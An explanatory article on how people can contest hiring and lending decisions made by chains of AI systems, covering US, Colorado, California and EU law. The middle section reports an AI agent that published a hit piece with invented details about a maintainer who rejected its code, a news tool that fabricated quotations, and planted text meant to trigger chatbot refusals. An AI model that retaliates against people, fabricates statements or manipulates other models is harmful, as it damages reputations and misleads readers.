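# Contesting decisions made by chains of AI systems

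## How a decision comes to rest on text written by another AI

Employers, lenders, insurers and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a payout or a benefit. The system that scores a person may work from text that another AI system wrote, such as a summary of a work history or a transcript of a phone call. A *chain of AI systems* is two or more systems connected so that the output of one is the input of another, and different companies often run the different parts. The *upstream system* writes the text, and the *downstream system* reads it and makes or shapes the decision. If the text is false, the downstream system can work as designed and still produce a decision that wrongs someone. *Contestability* is that person's practical ability to find out about the decision, challenge it and get it changed.

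Hiring shows how ordinary such chains have become. According to Fortune's *Robots screening robots* (2026), more than half of job candidates use AI to apply and nearly 90% of companies use AI to screen them, so a good many applications must already go from one AI system straight into another. (Those figures cover any use of AI in screening. The share of companies that let a score reject someone before a person has looked is a different number, and presumably a smaller one.)

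### Rosa's application

In an invented example, Rosa applies for a job with an employer that screens applicants with the help of two *vendors*, companies that supply AI systems or their output. Vendor A's system turns documents about each applicant into a short profile. One of those documents records that Rosa reported misconduct at an earlier job, but the profile describes her as having been dismissed for misconduct. Vendor B's system reads the profile but not the original document, and gives her a score of 54. The employer's own system rejects everyone who scores below 60, so it rejects Rosa. The employer is the *deciding organisation*, the body whose decision affects her.

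Each party has a piece of the story:

| Party | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Knowledge of what really happened; a rejection message | The profile, the score, the vendors' names |
| Vendor A | The source text and the profile | The score and the decision |
| Vendor B | The profile and the score of 54 | The source text |
| Employer | The score, the cut-off of 60 and the decision | The source text, and any reason to doubt the profile |

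Rosa would notice the mistake immediately, but she is the one person who can't see the sentence that contains it. Vendor A could find it by comparing two texts it already stores, but nothing prompts it to look. Unless a law requires the employer to tell her more, as US law does for certain decisions, Rosa learns only that the employer has rejected her application.

Even if she had the score, she could not work backwards from it to its cause. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that the outputs of AI systems are often "non-injective", meaning that two or more different inputs can give the same output. A 54 might come from a thin work history or a missing qualification as easily as from a false dismissal.

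### Contracted pipelines and open chains

Rosa's case is a *contracted pipeline*, in which the vendors know of one another and their contracts set out who delivers what to whom. Her difficulty is that she isn't a party to any of those contracts. Still, someone could list all the companies involved, and a regulator or court could in principle work through the list.

In an *open chain*, the downstream system finds the text on the web or in a shared record. The upstream operator may not know that the downstream system exists, and the downstream operator may know nothing about the text's origin except a web address. Copying can obscure the origin further. Hopkins and colleagues describe how AI-generated falsehoods can enter platforms and search results, come to seem legitimate there, and end up in the training data for later models. An open chain can also feed a contracted one, as when a vendor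 fills its profiles by searching the web.

A well-documented case from February 2026 shows an open chain, though it did not lead to a decision about a job. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language, rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. He identified the account as an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Project policy requires a human who understands any new code to take part in submitting it. The account then published an attack on him. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the post drew on his coding history and personal information from the web, attributed his refusal to fear and prejudice, and presented invented details as fact.

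Shambaugh also feared that if his next employer's personnel department had ChatGPT review his application, it would find the post and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. He named no recruiter whose system had done this, but he had some grounds for the fear. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to the agent's blog and had not read his account or the full discussion. A downstream system that retrieves only the attack is in much the same position. However, when Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research the affair, their safety filters often ended the chat. Readers of his blog suggested that this sometimes happened because people had planted text in the agent's code repositories that triggers refusals in Anthropic's Claude models.

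The day after Shambaugh's first post, the technology news site Ars Technica ran an article about the affair with quotations that a second AI tool had generated and that he had never spoken or written. Shambaugh guessed that the reporter's tool couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI scrapers, and produced plausible quotations instead. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the reporter said he was ill and in a hurry, and mistook a ChatGPT paraphrase of the blog for Shambaugh's own words. On either account, checking the quotations against the blog would have caught the error, as checking the source would in Rosa's case. The site withdrew the article and acknowledged "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" in its *Editor's Note* (2026). The correction took only days because the article was public and Shambaugh read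 it. A profile that one vendor sends to another would not be public, and the person it describes would not read it.

The site then dismissed the reporter, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed, and the dismissal became material for an open chain. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, hosts a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* summarises why a named person lost his job, and the summary is labelled "AI generated". The summary agrees with the press reports about the firing. But a system that writes profiles of job applicants could easily pick up text like this, and might leave out the label.

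Less is known about who was behind the agent. Six days after the attack, its operator came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment. According to the account Shambaugh published, the operator gave the agent replies of five to ten words, had not told it to attack anyone, and had not read the post before it went up. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no one company had a full view of what the agent was doing. These claims are hard to check. Before the operator appeared, 404 Media had warned that the public evidence could not show whether an agent had acted alone or a person was posing as one. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that no agent was involved. He based the first figure partly on activity data, which showed that the post appeared eight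 hours into a 59-hour stretch of work at regular intervals. He had no logs beyond the agent's public actions on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The operator has since deleted the virtual machine and the server the agent ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), and any private logs were presumably lost with them.

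### How testers measure falsehoods

A single case doesn't show how common such errors are, but AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), offers a partial measure. It scores accuracy and "non-hallucination" separately. This matters because a model that lacks an answer can either decline or make one up. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses and gets them all wrong. Both have the same accuracy, but the second has given 40 false answers.

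Neither score applies directly to profiles, because the test measures recall of facts, whereas Vendor A's system was given the relevant document and misread it as saying the opposite. Artificial Analysis tests reading separately in its Decision Index, where models must extract facts and make decisions from 1,500 documents, including résumés.

The non-hallucination score is more informative about how models handle gaps. If a document is missing or a web page will not load, a model can leave a blank or produce an answer anyway. Shambaugh's guess about the invented quotations describes this situation. If models differ much in how often they answer anyway, Vendor A's choice of model may matter a good deal to Rosa, who knows nothing about it.

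### Many hands, and four kinds of redress

Suppose Rosa somehow learns of the false line and complains. The employer replies that it applied the same cut-off to everyone, Vendor B that it scored the profile it received, and Vendor A that its profiles are only an aid, which customers ought to check. Each reply is partly true, but Rosa still has no job. Writers on computing and responsibility call this the problem of *many hands*. When many people and organisations contribute to an outcome, each can shift the blame until nobody is held responsible. Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains make the problem worse, because firms keep few records that span companies, and people who are harmed may go from one technical support channel to the next without result.

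The paper's own example is hypothetical and set in hospitals. A voice-to-text model transcribes doctors' notes into electronic patient records, and a second company's model reads those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The voice-to-text company then releases an update that improves its model overall but makes it worse at transcribing certain medical terms when doctors with certain accents speak them. The sepsis estimates go wrong, doctors respond too slowly to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis company, even though its model has not changed. The sepsis company may not know that the voice-to-text company exists, and the voice-to-text company may never learn what its update did. People first blame the system nearest the decision, which in Rosa's case would be Vendor B's.

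The example also shows that vendors in a contracted pipeline may not know one another. A hospital that signs a separate contract with each vendor may be the only party with a full list of the vendors.

What could anyone do for Rosa? Hopkins and colleagues sort the possible responses to harm into four:

- *Recourse* halts the harm. The employer suspends the rejection and stops relying on the profile. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "recourse" means the steps that a person can take to reverse a prediction about them, a narrower idea.)
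- *Repair* corrects the harm, with the aim of returning the person to where they were before. Vendor A fixes the profile, Vendor B scores it afresh, and the employer reconsiders her.
- *Reparation* is compensation, for example for the wages she lost.
- *Prevention* acts before the harm occurs. Vendor A might compare every statement about a dismissal with its source before a profile goes out.

All four presuppose that somebody has recognised the harm. The typology leaves this precondition off its list, but for Rosa it is most of the problem.

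Redress also depends on two further conditions. It must be *achievable*, meaning technically, physically and legally possible, and there must be *consensus*, meaning that the parties whose cooperation it needs either agree to it or have no choice. One condition can hold without the other. If a single company ran both systems, it could trace Rosa's error internally, and Hopkins and colleagues agree that this may make repair more tractable. But such a company has little incentive to admit fault, and outsiders cannot see its internal workings. Among independent firms, claims for compensation are fairly straightforward once everyone knows who took part and what each system did, but often nobody knows this. The paper bases these arguments on organisational theory and one invented case, and has no data on how often people obtain any of the four kinds of redress, so it is useful for laying out the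 possibilities. It does show that an apology from the employer, or even a corrected profile, would leave much of Rosa's loss unrepaired.

### What a challenge requires

To get from a rejection message to any of these remedies, Rosa has to accomplish roughly the following:

1. Learn that the employer's decision rested on a score, and the score on a profile. US law uses the term *adverse action* for a refusal or a worsening of terms that triggers a duty to notify the person.
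2. Obtain the reasons. "Your score was too low" will not do. She needs to hear of the supposed dismissal, and an accurate account of how Vendor B's system reached 54 would only repeat the falsehood as a fact about her.
3. Trace the false line to the system that wrote it. This takes a *provenance record* from each company, showing which inputs, systems and people produced a given output, and preferably a *trace identifier*, a number passed from system to system so that records of the same case can be matched. Put in order, the records form an *audit trail*, from which an outsider can reconstruct the decision. Working out which system, step or piece of content caused the outcome is *attribution*. One way to go about it is *replay*: run Rosa's case again with the false line removed, and see whether she reaches 60.
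4. Have someone with the power to change the decision review it, with the source text to hand.
5. Get the profile corrected, along with any copies that Vendor A has sent elsewhere.
6. Claim compensation for what she lost in the meantime, from whichever of the three companies owes it.

Rosa does not have to take these in order. She could ask for a review on the day of the rejection, before she knows anything about Vendor A. But a reviewer who opens only the profile will find a dismissal for misconduct and a low score consistent with it, and will probably see nothing wrong.

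## Adverse-action notices under US law

No general federal law requires an American employer to tell Rosa why it rejected her. A lender that refused her a loan would owe her specific reasons, normally within 30 days. This difference comes from two statutes that Congress passed in the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires lenders, employers and others who use a *consumer report* to disclose which agency supplied it. A consumer report is information about a person that a consumer reporting agency supplies for decisions on credit, work, insurance or similar matters. Congress wrote the FCRA's definitions for credit bureaus and did not anticipate text that one machine writes for another to read, so Rosa's position depends a good deal on how her two vendors fit those definitions.

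### The reasons a lender must give

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets the detailed rules under ECOA in Regulation B, and section 1002.9 covers notices. The lender is responsible for the notice, regardless of who built its software. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the 30 days start once the lender has all the information it normally considers. The notice must contain either the principal reasons for the refusal or a statement of the applicant's right to ask for them. The applicant then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to reply.

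The reasons in an adverse-action notice must be specific. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes two reasons that the regulation rules out: that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards, and that she did not reach a qualifying score. So "you scored 54 and needed 60" would not be enough. The lender must name the factors it actually considered or scored, and it can't leave out a principal one even if the connection with creditworthiness looks odd (the commentary's example is "age of automobile"). The regulation doesn't fix the number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

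The CFPB provides sample notices that list common reasons. Under Regulation B's Appendix C, a lender whose actual reason isn't listed must add it or write it in under "other", rather than choose the closest listed reason. For example, the sample list includes length of employment and irregular employment, but not dismissal for misconduct.

Under the commentary, however, a creditor "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason and leave Rosa to guess whether hers was too short. By the same logic, it might write only "employment record". Rosa's lawyer could answer with another of the CFPB's examples, in which a lender that refuses credit because of unpaid debts in a credit history must name the delinquent debts rather than just mention the credit report. A dismissal in an employment record looks rather like a delinquent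 debt in a credit history. The commentary doesn't settle which comparison is right.

Suppose a lender receives Vendor A's profile of an applicant, and its system adds up points for four factors and rejects anyone who scores below 60 (the figures are invented). One method the CFPB accepts for choosing which reasons to give is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and to report the factors with the largest shortfalls.

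| Factor | Rosa's points | Average for those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 17 | 16 | +1 |
| Existing debts | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Length of residence | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Employment record | 12 | 19 | −7 |
| Total | 54 | 61 | −7 |

Employment record is clearly the principal reason, and seven more points would have put Rosa above the cutoff. But the method identifies only the factor, not the sentence that lowered her score, and the notice rule doesn't require anyone to check whether that sentence is true.

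The method also requires a system that scores each factor separately. If the lender uses a language model that reads the whole profile and returns a score of 54, there are no points for individual factors to compare. The lender may use another method if it gives substantially similar results, but would first have to find out which factors affected the score.

Rosa might learn more from a cruder system. When a single item triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that item. A lender that automatically refused everyone with a dismissal for misconduct would therefore have to disclose the false claim to her, whereas a lender using a score can give the reason as "employment record".

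### Information from outside companies

Under the FCRA, a company that takes adverse action based wholly or partly on a consumer report must notify the person and give the reporting agency's name, address and telephone number. The company must also tell her that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it, and that she has the right to a free copy of the report if she asks within 60 days and to dispute errors in it. A lender that relied on a credit score must add the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if recent credit inquiries are one of them. The CFPB warns that listing these factors does not satisfy ECOA. They may differ from the lender's reasons for refusing credit, so the lender must give both.

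Employers have a further duty, which is probably the most valuable one in federal law for Rosa. Before an employer rejects someone because of a consumer report, it must give her a copy of the report and a written description of her rights. According to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, the employer then waits a reasonable time before sending the adverse-action notice. The employer also needs her written permission before it obtains the report. A system that automatically rejects everyone below 60 leaves no time to send the copy and wait, so if the FCRA covers Rosa's case, the employer's process is unlawful as it stands.

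The FCRA has a weaker rule for information from third parties that are not reporting agencies, which covers only personal credit. When a lender refuses an applicant, it must tell her that she can ask about the information. If she writes within 60 days, the lender must disclose the nature of the information, but not who supplied it. Job applicants have no equivalent, apart from a separate rule about information from a company's own affiliates.

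Rosa's notices therefore depend on what she applied for and on the legal status of companies she has never heard of. The table assumes that a deciding organisation "uses" Vendor A's profile even when only another system reads it. A vendor's lawyers might well dispute that assumption.

| Application | Which vendor is a reporting agency? | What Rosa receives | Does she see the false line? |
|---|---|---|---|
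| Job | Neither | Perhaps only the rejection | No |
| Job | Vendor A | A copy of the profile before the rejection, then a notice naming Vendor A | Yes, in time to object |
| Job | Vendor B | A copy of Vendor B's report, then a notice naming Vendor B | Only if the report repeats it |
| Loan | Neither | The principal reasons, and a right to ask about the nature of outside information | Perhaps in outline |
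| Loan | Vendor A | The principal reasons, a notice naming Vendor A, and a free copy on request | Yes, after the refusal and if she asks |

If Vendor B were the only reporting agency, Rosa could still trace the decision back to the profile. An agency must disclose, on request, the information in a person's file and where it came from. It can withhold risk scores and predictors, so she might get the profile, which is more useful to her, but not the score of 54.

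Federal law does not require anyone to mention AI in any of these cases, so the notice would look the same whether a clerk typed the profile or a model generated it.

### The guidance that the bureau withdrew

Between 2022 and 2024 the CFPB issued three circulars on how these rules apply to algorithms. It warned lenders in Circular 2022-03 that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific reasons, and in Circular 2023-03 it warned them against treating the sample form's list as a safe harbour. In Circular 2024-06 it took the view that employers who buy background dossiers or algorithmic scores about workers must follow the FCRA. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists all three as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

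The statutes, Regulation B and the official commentary remain in force, so the change may be smaller for lenders than it sounds. Even without a circular, the commentary requires reasons that accurately describe the factors scored, and a lender that can't identify those factors can't comply.

Job applicants have lost more, because the CFPB now has no current guidance on whether a vendor's score is a consumer report. On the same day, the bureau withdrew a 2024 advisory opinion on file disclosure, which had told reporting agencies to reveal both the original source of an item and any intermediary that passed it on. That instruction was about the most useful federal guidance for people affected by decisions made by chains of AI systems.

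### Is a match score a consumer report?

The courts may answer this question instead. On 20 January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, a hiring platform that various Fortune 500 companies use, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). They filed in California state court, and the case is now in federal court in California. *Kistler v. Eightfold* is about disclosure, unlike *Mobley v. Workday*, which is a discrimination suit.

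The *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint* alleges that Eightfold uses hidden AI to collect "sensitive and often inaccurate information" about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5 for employers. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs also say that applicants often don't know Eightfold is involved and have no real chance to dispute what it produces. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, Eightfold and its customers owed them disclosures, a request for consent and a way to correct errors.

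Their argument requires the FCRA to cover both the kind of information in the score and the kind of company Eightfold is. The Act covers information about a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics and mode of living, as well as credit history, and Fisher Phillips point out that it applies to outside companies that assemble such material for hiring. Eightfold's platform allegedly labels people "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads their applications. *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), from the law firm Fox Rothschild, argues that the case for calling a tool's output a consumer report grows stronger the further the tool goes beyond organising facts, such as job titles and dates, and into inferring a candidate's qualities.

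Eightfold contests the second part. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses information the applicants themselves supplied. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the motion. Under the statute, a reporting agency assembles or evaluates information about people to furnish reports to third parties. An employer that used a spreadsheet to analyse its own applications would not turn the spreadsheet's maker into a reporting agency.

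The source of the data matters a good deal, since the plaintiffs also accuse Eightfold of scraping third-party sources. The comparison with a spreadsheet is fairly good if Eightfold only rearranged what applicants uploaded, although the company still did the evaluating, but it looks weak if Eightfold scraped data from elsewhere. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* mentions another possible defence, the FCRA's exemption for information solely about "transactions or experiences" between a person and whoever makes the report. This would help Vendor A very little, because Rosa's profile concerns her dealings with an earlier employer, not with Vendor A.

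Rosa's case also shows a limit to Fox Rothschild's test. The damaging item in her profile is a statement of fact about a dismissal, not an inference about her personality. But a company that gathers such facts about people and sells them to employers is close to a traditional background checker. Vendor A looks like a reporting agency if it collects its documents from former employers and databases, but it can make Eightfold's argument if the employer provides the documents and Vendor A only condenses them.

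The question was apparently still open on 1 October 2026, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described the suit as testing whether AI scoring triggers reporting duties. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (2026) claims more than the courts have decided, but the text is more careful. It reports that more than 95% of US employers run background checks before hiring, so most of them must already have a procedure for sending FCRA notices. A ruling for the plaintiffs would mean applying that procedure to match scores.

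### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 but never put it into effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains that the new law drops the mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. Its remaining requirements mostly concern notice. The law covers employment, lending, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services, with several exemptions for insurers and health-care bodies.

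A company must give notice before it uses a covered system, though a prominent public posting is enough. If the system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the company has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it, a simple way to request more information, and an explanation of her rights to correction and human review. If she requests more, the company must provide the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data, but only to the extent that the developer has supplied these details. She has to request the data itself separately. The statute therefore requires less than Crosman (2026) describes in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, which says that banks will have to show customers all the data AI used to refuse them.

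The statute exempts tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. Vendor A couldn't rely on this exemption in Rosa's case, because its profile goes to a scoring system. If a recruiter had instead read the profile, believed it and turned her down, there would have been no score and probably no covered system. Rosa would then have received no notice, even though the same false sentence would have led to her rejection.

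The state's attorney general has to write rules to fill in the details. A draft of August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would give Rosa far more than federal law does. In Colorado, under that draft, her employer would have to:

- state the principal reasons specifically, and disclose any factor that led to automatic denial;
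- give her the score of 54, and identify the personal data behind it;
- describe the role of the scoring system, of any human reviewer and of "other ADMT or similar systems" (ADMT is automated decision-making technology);
- on request, name every source of her data, including the original source and any intermediary or vendor.

The third item could finally reveal that an AI system wrote the profile. The fourth closely resembles the federal opinion on file disclosure that the CFPB had withdrawn a year earlier, and it would give her Vendor A's name. An employer that can't explain how the system influenced the decision would be in breach. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, tells employers in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) that they will not be able to use a tool for hiring in Colorado if its vendor cannot produce the reasons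 for an individual output. Ogletree, another employment law firm, suggests that employers may need contracts that guarantee them access to source information.

The draft would also require a "midstream developer", a company that builds another company's covered system into its own product, to obtain the upstream developer's documentation and make it available downstream. This would help answer general questions, such as what a system is for and where it tends to fail, but the documentation wouldn't include what Vendor A's system wrote about Rosa.

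It is uncertain whether all of this will survive. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complains that several provisions go beyond the statute and asks for at least twelve months to adapt after the final rules appear. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, and the Chamber reasonably replies that this promise is not binding. Consumer groups want stricter rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies continue to avoid responsibility.

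The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives 1 January 2027 as the start date and doesn't mention a suspension. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended because xAI has sued, but xAI's suit challenged the 2024 Act, which no longer exists.

Rosa could not sue under the law if her employer ignored it. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice duties. Until 2030, a company that can still fix a violation generally gets 60 days to do so, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly.

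### California's narrower trigger

California's rules on automated decisions, under the state's privacy act, take effect on the same day but apply to fewer systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The business must also have annual revenue above about $28 million or deal heavily in personal data, whereas Colorado has no size threshold.

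Rosa's employer rejects everyone who scores below 60 with no person involved, so California's rules apply if the employer is large enough. It would have to notify her before or when it collects the information it plans to process. This notice is fuller than Colorado's. It covers the categories of information that affect the output, how the business uses the output, what part a human plays, and her right to opt out where she has one. After the rejection, it is up to her to ask how the system processed her information and what output it produced. The answer should include her score of 54 and some account of how the system reached it. The rules require businesses to offer either an opt-out or a human appeal, except for hiring systems that only assess applicants' ability to perform the job and do so without unlawful discrimination.

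If a recruiter properly reviews Vendor B's score, California's rules no longer cover the case, but Colorado's still do as long as the score affected the outcome. Colorado also requires the employer to write to Rosa, whereas in California she must know to ask.

### Do the notices appear?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for these documents and found audit reports from only 18 and notices from only 13.

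The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An employer with no notice may be violating the law, may have concluded that its tool falls outside it, or may use no such tool. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, so Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

The city has not done much better at telling them apart. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

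Unlike the other laws, New York's requires notice in advance but no reasons afterwards, so its record is only a rough guide to theirs. But under Colorado's "materially influence" and California's "substantially replace" tests, the company that would have to send the notice also decides first whether the law applies. If Rosa hears nothing, she will not know whether no AI system was involved, whether her employer decided that the law did not apply, or whether it failed to send a required notice.

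## The right to an explanation under EU and UK law

In the European Union, Rosa could ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about her without waiting for a notice or knowing whether the company used AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives her this right, and the company normally has a month to reply. The UK kept its own version of the regulation when it left the EU and has since rewritten the part on automated decisions.

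These duties fall on the *controller*, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. A company that only processes data on a controller's instructions is a *processor*, and Rosa's rights are against the controller it works for. Her employer is a controller. Each vendor could be a controller or a processor, depending on its contracts and on what it does in practice, neither of which Rosa can see.

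### What Articles 13 to 15 and 22 give her

Article 13 covers data a controller collects from the person herself, and Article 14 covers data it gets elsewhere. Both require the controller to tell her, without being asked, who it is, why it is processing her data and who will receive them. Under Article 14 it must also disclose the source, usually within a month. So if Vendor A is a controller, it should have told Rosa about its documents soon after it got them, unless it could show that this would take disproportionate effort.

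Article 15, the right of access, entitles Rosa to a copy of her data and any available information about where they came from. She can also ask who received them. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that people are normally entitled to the recipients' names, not just categories such as "recruitment technology companies".

All of this applies however the company reached its decision. If the decision is automated under Article 22, Articles 13 to 15 also require the company to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for the person. Most of the case law concerns Article 15(1)(h), which contains this duty as part of the right of access.

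Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

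Rosa's rejection is a very clear case for Article 22 because the employer's system rejects everyone below 60 and no person looks at the result. The regulation's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. It is harder to say whether the rejection is lawful. The EU's data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically, but an employer with forty would struggle to make that argument.

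Article 22 does not mention an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, which says that safeguards should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but are not binding on their own. This difference between the recital and the article led to a long academic dispute.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

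Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman began the debate over this right in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They argued that the regulation would in effect create such a right, relying mainly on the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". They suggested that an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, for example which features matter most.

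Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one particular decision. A company can give the general kind before it has decided anything, but the particular kind only afterwards. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide information around the time they obtain the data, when there is no decision to explain yet. Article 15(1)(h) uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future, so they read it as covering the same general information. They also pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the negotiators left it in the recital. On this view, Rosa could learn that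 the employer scores applicants on their work history, but not why she got 54.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and that she needs it to use her other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also thought the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision was much less sharp than Wachter and her co-authors had claimed. Anyone who fully understands how a deterministic system works and has one person's inputs can work out that person's result. People can also make access requests after a decision, regardless of when the notices under Articles 13 and 14 are given.

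Their point about deterministic systems is now a little dated. A language model that samples its output might score the same profile 54 on one run and 58 on the next, so a general account would not be enough to work out Rosa's exact score. But their argument about purpose doesn't rely on determinism, and it is close to the one the Court of Justice later adopted.

### SCHUFA: a score can be the decision

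All the rights to information about "logic" depend on an automated decision under Article 22. In a chain of AI systems, it may be unclear who has made such a decision, and the dispute left this question open. A case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores to lenders and other businesses, addressed it.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method. It cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which elements went into the calculation or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred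 the case to the Court of Justice.

According to Noguera's *Introductory Note* (2024) to the judgment, the difficulty was that SCHUFA produced the score automatically but did not decide on the loan, while the bank left the final decision on the loan to an employee. Businesses had generally assumed that having a human make the final decision kept them outside Article 22.

On 7 December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The effect on OQ was significant because the bank drew "strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

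The Court also considered what would follow if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA could refuse to give an explanation on the ground that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally wouldn't have the information. Rosa's problem is nearly the same, but concerns a job rather than a loan.

The judgment also settled a point that Wachter and her co-authors had identified as ambiguous. Article 22 is a prohibition, so a company breaches it even if nobody objects. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied, and the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German statute that might have authorised it.

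### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

The later case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK, because a credit agency's automated assessment had found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency appealed, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It still gave CK no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that she had already received enough.

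According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and its information, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. But the profiling behind the refusal had apparently found the opposite. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should get the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert thought she should also get a list of scores from the surrounding twelve months so that she could check the information.

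The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied". The Court did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the requirement, and complexity doesn't excuse a controller from explaining. The Court reasoned largely as Selbst and Powles had, that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

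The judgment covers only automated decisions under Article 22, a limit Wachter and her co-authors were right about. A recruiter who genuinely weighs up a score before rejecting someone therefore probably owes no explanation under the judgment.

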